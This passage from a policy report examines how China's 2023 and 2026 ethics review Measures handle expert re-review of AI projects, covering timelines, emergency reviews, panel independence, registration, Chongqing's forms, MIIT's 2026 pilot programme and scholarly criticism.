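| 5 May | Local authority sends the company the panel's "agree" | End of the second 30 days |
| 12 May | Committee approves the project and work can start | No set limit |
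| 12 November | Committee completes its first follow-up review | Generally within six months |
| 1 December | Committee accepts an application to remove the remote operators | New 30 days begin |
| 31 December | Committee passes the changed project | End of the 30 days |
| 3 January 2028 | Local authority receives the second request | New 30 days begin |
| 2 February | Local authority sends the panel's second opinion | End of the 30 days |

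The company waits 72 days for its first approval, which is not long for a project that may take years. The wait may be longer in complex cases, because the committee may extend its own review period. The 2023 Measures require the department to reply "generally" within 30 days. The 2026 AI Measures omit "generally", which makes the limit firmer for AI, but they provide no remedy if the department is late, and the lack of a reply does not count as approval.

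The committee does the follow-up reviews, and the panel reviews the project again only if its ethical risks change significantly. The project leader has to notice and report such changes, and the committee assesses them. In the meantime, the committee may let work continue or suspend it.

Many changes to AI systems are harder to classify than removing the remote operators. A team may retrain its software every few weeks, and each version may behave a little differently. The Measures do not define a "major" change, so a company could make a series of small updates without ever returning to the panel, even if together they changed the system a great deal.

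### Emergencies

Both sets of Measures have a faster procedure for public emergencies, such as an epidemic in which a city wants autonomous vehicles to deliver medicine. Under the 2023 Measures, an emergency review, including the expert re-review, should generally take no more than 72 hours. The 2023 Measures do not divide that time between the committee and the panel, so a slow committee could leave the experts with only a few hours.

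The 2026 AI Measures keep the 72 hours and add that the committee's preliminary review, before the expert re-review, should generally take no more than 36 hours. If the committee accepts an application at 9 a.m. on Monday, it should finish its preliminary review by 9 p.m. on Tuesday. The panel's re-review and the final decision would then have until 9 a.m. on Thursday.

That calculation assumes that the 72 hours still include the panel's work. The 2026 text does not repeat the 2023 sentence that included it, but the assumption is reasonable because the 2023 Measures apply where the 2026 text has no rule. If the 72 hours do not include the panel's work, an emergency panel for AI has no special time limit. The August 2025 draft applied the 36 hours to "preparatory work", while the final text clearly applies them to the committee's actual review.

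The 2026 AI rules are looser about outside advisers in emergency reviews. The 2023 Measures require a committee to invite one if it has no member from the relevant field, whereas the 2026 rules only allow it to invite advisers when necessary. Only the 2023 Measures ban using an emergency as an excuse to lower ethical standards, but that ban should still apply to AI.

### How independent is the panel?

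The panel is more independent of the applicant than the ethics committee is. A company appoints its own committee and pays for its work, while a government department chooses the panel. The company cannot replace a panel expert who asks difficult questions, and its committee cannot lawfully ignore the panel's conclusion if it is "disagree".

The panel has much less protection from the department that convenes it. Organisations must take effective measures to let their ethics committees work independently, but no article places the same duty on a department towards its panel. The Measures require all ethics reviews to be independent and impartial as a general principle, but they do not require the department to draw names at random, appoint experts for fixed terms or publish the panel's reasons. Any of these would make it harder to choose experts for the answer they are likely to give. The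 two-thirds rule, under which four of five experts must vote for an approval, offers limited protection because the department picks all five.

This matters most when the department has an interest in the project. A provincial government may want a local AI company to succeed because of the jobs and tax revenue it brings. A ministry may convene a panel on a project at a university or institute that it runs. One practical reason to send these applicants to Beijing is that a provincial department may find it hard to refuse a powerful central enterprise. But when an institution belongs to the ministry, a panel from outside the institution is still within the organisation that controls it.

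Geopolitechs describes the system as keeping ethics review inside organisations while preserving the state's ultimate supervisory authority. This description fits the rules on panels better than the idea of a fully independent expert body. A department that wants a critical review can appoint critical experts and give them the power to stop a project, but if it wants the project to go ahead, the Measures give the experts few means of resisting apart from their votes.

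## What is known about how the system works in practice?

Little is known about how expert re-review works in practice for AI. There is no known published panel decision on an AI project, list of panel members or count of cases. Reviews may have taken place without being made public, since departments have no duty to publish their panels' work and companies have little reason to announce that a product needed a second ethics review. Most of the available evidence consists of the records organisations must file, the forms one city uses and the tasks MIIT set in a 2026 pilot programme.

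### What goes on the registration platform

Under Articles 43 to 45 of the 2023 Measures, an organisation must register a listed project on the registration platform within 30 days of the project's approval and update the entry if the details change. By 31 March each year, it must report on its ethics committee's work and listed projects during the previous year. The 2026 AI Measures apply the same duties to AI projects and also require service centres to register and report. In the Guangzhou example, the committee approves the driverless-car software on 12 May 2027. The company then has until 11 June to register the project and until 31 March 2028 to send its first annual report.

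A user manual shows what the platform looked like when it opened. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (2023) wrote it in November 2023, just before the Measures took effect. An entry for a listed project goes through four steps:

1. The organisation's administrator creates the entry and chooses who will fill it in.
2. The research team enters basic information, the project plan and related documents, and sends the entry to the ethics committee.
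3. The committee adds the results of its own review and of the expert re-review.
4. The administrator checks the entry, then returns it for changes or submits it to MOST.

Neither the expert panel nor the department that convened it has its own step in the platform's process. The ethics committee enters the panel's opinion, so the platform's record of the outside check comes from the organisation being checked. The department could compare the entry with its own copy of the opinion, but the manual does not describe a routine for doing so.

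Supervising departments can search and open the entries. The manual says the platform should help ministries and local governments track projects and identify risks, so provincial authorities presumably have access too. The manual does not describe any public access.

Officials could search the platform for a project by its name, its leader, its status or whether it had public funding, but not by research field, list entry or the panel's answer. To find every highly autonomous decision system in the country, they would have had to guess from the project names or open the entries one by one. MOST may have improved the search tools since. The 2026 AI Measures require it to share AI registrations with the competent departments, which would be hard if the platform could not pick out the AI projects.

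Even a complete total from the platform would differ from the number of re-reviews. Projects have to be registered only once they are approved, so those that a panel rejected need not appear. Projects that the committee left off the list would also be missing, while those exempt from re-review probably would appear. Officials could use the platform to follow risky projects that are going ahead, but they would learn much less from it about how often panels reject projects.

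### What Chongqing asks for

Chongqing is a city with the rank of a province. Its guidelines, in force since 1 February 2025, mostly repeat the national procedure, but they come with forms that show what a local government wants to know. Three of the forms deal with re-review:

| Form | What it asks | Who keeps or receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual check | How many projects went to re-review | Municipal science bureau, by 31 March |
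| Project ledger | Which procedure each project followed, who reviewed it and when | Ethics committee |
| Project registration form | Whether the project is on the list, whether the organisation reported it to the city or a ministry, and what the panel answered | Apparently the ethics committee |

The national rules do not require a committee to tell anyone when it decides that a project is not on the list. The registration form partly solves this problem in Chongqing, where the committee should at least have a written answer on file. An inspector who found "no" on the form for a driverless car could ask the committee to explain. However, the inspector would first have to know which file to open, and the form has no field for the committee's reasons.

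The annual check is less useful for AI because it records only one total for re-reviews. The bureau cannot tell from that total whether an organisation sent a chatbot or a stem-cell experiment to a panel. Another form records how many of a committee's members specialise in medicine, life sciences, AI, ethics and law, so the bureau may know more about how many AI specialists sit on committees than about how many AI projects went to re-review.

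The first year in which the guidelines applied almost throughout was 2025, and organisations should have submitted their figures for it by 31 March 2026. The bureau should therefore be able to total the re-reviews they reported, but no published total is known.

Unlike the national rules, the guidelines also extend ethics review to supplying, buying and using AI products, and to making AI policies and technical standards. They could therefore cover a company that only buys a finished system. Such a company would probably not have to go to a panel, because Chongqing uses the national re-review list, whose AI entries cover research and development. The guidelines are also, by their own description, general guidance, so the bureau probably would not insist on an ethics review for routine purchases such as a chatbot subscription.

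Chongqing's documents and the Sichuan expert pool that 周 and colleagues described show procedures that are ready for use, but neither is evidence that a panel has met to discuss an AI project.

### The 2026 pilot programme

A target in MIIT's pilot programme is the clearest sign that AI re-reviews were due to take place. MIIT announced the programme on 9 May 2026, and it ran from 1 June to 30 November. According to Xinhua, it started in provinces and province-level cities that already had a national pilot zone for AI innovation. Each of these nominated one or two cities and had until 20 May to submit a plan.

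SESEC reports that provincial authorities had to carry out at least three expert reviews of high-risk AI activities during the pilot. This minimum seems to apply to each province, so ten participating provinces would have had to complete at least 30 between them. MIIT wanted to use the results to update the re-review list.

The modest target of three suggests that MIIT did not expect many listed projects, or that it thought the provinces needed practice before they could handle more. Lack of experience was a problem, as 周 and colleagues pointed out in 2024, and a few trial cases are a sensible start. But a province that needs three cases in six months may choose easy ones. The pilot also gave regions a reason to finish their reviews without trouble, because it offered successful regions publicity, funding and favourable policies.

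The programme was also to produce more than five standards, a database of ethics risk cases, and technical tools for reviewers. Cities were to test existing guidelines on AI risk assessment and generative AI, refer organisations without a committee to local review centres, and pilot certification of companies' ethics management. MIIT planned to check progress every month and promised training materials, regular courses and a national network to monitor ethics risks.

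The case database could supply the published examples that the re-review list lacks, but SESEC does not say whether it will be public.

The six-month pilot was long enough to test the panel procedure but not the follow-ups after approval. Even a project approved on the first day was not due for its first six-monthly follow-up until the pilot was over.

MIIT said at a government press conference on 26 August 2026 that it was organising ethics reviews and services in several cities, according to *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (Beijing News, 2026). The article does not name the cities or give the number of projects they had reviewed. The participating cities must now send MIIT their final reports. If MIIT publishes them, they should show whether the provinces met the target and how often panels disagreed with a committee.

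### The first service centres

MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026) reported on 20 August that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research arm of MIIT, was preparing a service centre to review AI projects and advise companies. CAICT's existing research centre on technology ethics planned to speed up the work in the second half of 2026, according to a presentation by its deputy head, Bi Chunli.

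A centre of this kind could help a small company that has no ethicist or lawyer to put on a committee. Because it would review projects from many companies, it could also make comparisons that a committee inside one company cannot. The drawback is that CAICT plans to both advise and review, which the 2026 AI Measures do not forbid.

MLex mentions reviews in general but does not say whether the centre would handle re-reviews. If the centre did, MIIT could delegate a panel's practical work to an institution under its own influence. That would probably make re-reviews quicker and more consistent, but it would add little independence.

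### What happens if an organisation skips re-review?

Chongqing's guidelines list several violations, including carrying out a listed project without passing both the ethics review and the expert re-review, forging an approval, going beyond the approved plan and obstructing a review. The responsible authority can impose penalties under existing law. The organisation or researcher may also have to pay compensation for any damage, and a court can convict them if they committed a crime.

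An organisation is the first to investigate violations by its own staff. If an engineer at a private company hid a listed project from the ethics committee, the company would investigate first. If the company or its head was the suspect, the investigation would pass to the department above it, or to the municipal science bureau if there was none. For a publicly funded project, the body that manages the funding programme investigates. These rules avoid the most obvious conflict of interest, but they still rely on a company to report an employee whose shortcut may have saved the company two months.

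The penalty for skipping re-review is harder to determine. Of the laws that the 2026 AI Measures cite, those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information mainly protect networks and data, so a company that skipped re-review but kept its data safe might not have broken any of them. The law on scientific and technological progress is a better fit because it covers research itself, but a company's lawyers could still argue about which provision applied.

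It is not clear whether any organisation has been punished for skipping re-review. The best-known Chinese punishment involving ethics approval is He Jiankui's prison sentence, which came almost four years before the 2023 Measures took effect. The authorities acted in that case after a scandal over gene-edited babies, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat a company that trained a news algorithm without expert re-review.

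### Is ethics review a formality?

Zhao Jingwu, a legal scholar at Beihang University, argues in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025) that ethics review in China often exists in form only. Zhao attributes this to confusion about the review's purpose. Review rests on social norms that are not legally binding, and it produces an ethical judgement about whether a project is reasonable. But the rules treat it as a way to control risk and do not make its scope, standards or procedure clear.

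Zhao proposes that only organisations in sensitive fields should have to set up a committee for formal reviews. The authorities would use the committee's findings together with a security risk assessment when deciding what measures to take, so a bad ethics review would have consequences outside the organisation.

The official position is that the newer rules have made the system more precise. *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) quotes Wei Yiming, an expert on industry and information technology, calling the 2026 text an "important extension, refinement and improvement" of China's ethics framework. This is partly true because a committee now has to ask whether users can override a system and whether its logs cover every stage, which is harder to answer as a formality than a general question about "controllability". But the text did not define "sensitive", so Zhao's complaint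 about unclear scope still applies.

周 and colleagues, who had also complained of rubber-stamping, saw outside experts as part of the solution and praised the 2023 Measures for pioneering expert re-review. Their view is plausible for listed projects, since a panel's verdict of "disagree" has real force even if the norms behind it are soft. But re-review does not help with the much larger number of projects that never reach a panel.

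Figures on committee and panel decisions could settle some of this disagreement. Zhao's description would look right if committees almost never refused a project or asked for changes, and the case for re-review would be stronger if panels often disagreed with committees. Chongqing's annual check does not collect this information. Committees report how many meetings and training sessions they held and how many projects they handled under each procedure, but not how many they refused, so a committee could report a lot of activity even if it approved every project.

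Ma Jie (2026) argues in *科技伦理审查的适应性机制研究* that the existing framework comes from biomedical research and is too static for AI. She says reviewers can reduce its principles to a checklist and balance them mechanically when they conflict. For example, a reviewer may approve a dataset once because a company has removed people's names, and consider the matter closed, although someone could later identify those people by combining it with other data.

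Ma's remedy is based on reflective equilibrium, a method the philosopher John Rawls described. Reviewers start with a principle, such as privacy, and their considered judgements about particular cases. If the principle and the judgements conflict, reviewers revise one or the other until the two are consistent, taking account of relevant scientific and social knowledge. For an AI project, reviewers would revisit their original judgement as the system and its uses change. Ma also wants committees to record their reasoning and publish as much of it as trade secrets and privacy allow.

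The Measures already provide for some of this. Committees must follow up on listed projects, and projects must return to the panel if their risk changes significantly. The Measures do not require anyone to publish the reasoning. More frequent reviews could also just produce more paperwork. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), in *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, warn that efforts to build ethics into every stage of an AI system's life cycle easily end in reports, audit records and "paper compliance". Their warning concerns AI ethics in general, but it applies to a committee that files a follow-up report every six months without testing the latest version of the software.

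### Do the reviewers know enough about AI?

A committee that takes its work seriously may still lack the knowledge to do it well. Liu Junrong, who heads a humanities and social sciences institute at Guangzhou Medical University, told Zhang Fan (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that ethics committees vary widely in ability. He was speaking about medicine, where members may have to judge subjects as different as brain-computer interfaces and stem cells. He said a committee needs members who know the relevant field, or at least an independent adviser who does.

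The 2026 AI Measures require every AI committee to include AI experts, and a large technology company can find them more easily than a provincial hospital can.

The 2026 AI Measures allow organisations working on a project together to accept each other's reviews. This saves time, but Liu Junrong warns that a leading hospital may be able to control a risk that another hospital cannot. Unless a study is fairly low-risk, he would have the second hospital carry out at least a simplified review, for example by two committee members. The same reasoning applies to AI, because a diagnostic system may work well with one hospital's scanners and patients and less well with another's.

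The national ethics commission's August 2026 guidance on medical imaging is the most detailed official response to this problem so far. Under the guidance, 刘 reports, developers should test whether an algorithm's results can be reproduced across devices, hospitals and patient groups. They should check for bias when collecting and labelling data and when training and evaluating the model, and they should be careful about training it on synthetic data. The algorithm's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) must reach an "appropriate" level.

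A committee member with little knowledge of AI can turn most of this guidance into useful questions, such as whether the team tested its neural network on scans from another hospital. Judging whether 90% sensitivity is "appropriate" for a particular disease still takes an expert, and the guidance is of little use to a committee assessing a news feed or a driverless car.

Software may take over some of the routine work. In July 2026, a team led by Fudan University in Shanghai released a new version of Mirror, a system of AI agents for ethics review (Fudan University, *Ethics Review Agent System "Mirror" 2.0 Debuts at WAIC 2026*, 2026). Liu Yao, who heads the research office of a hospital in Hefei, told Zhang Fan that AI is good at finding inconsistencies between documents, such as a research plan that mentions 20 participants and a consent form that mentions 200. He would leave the decision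 to the committee, because weighing a project's risks against its benefits takes more than comparing documents with rules.
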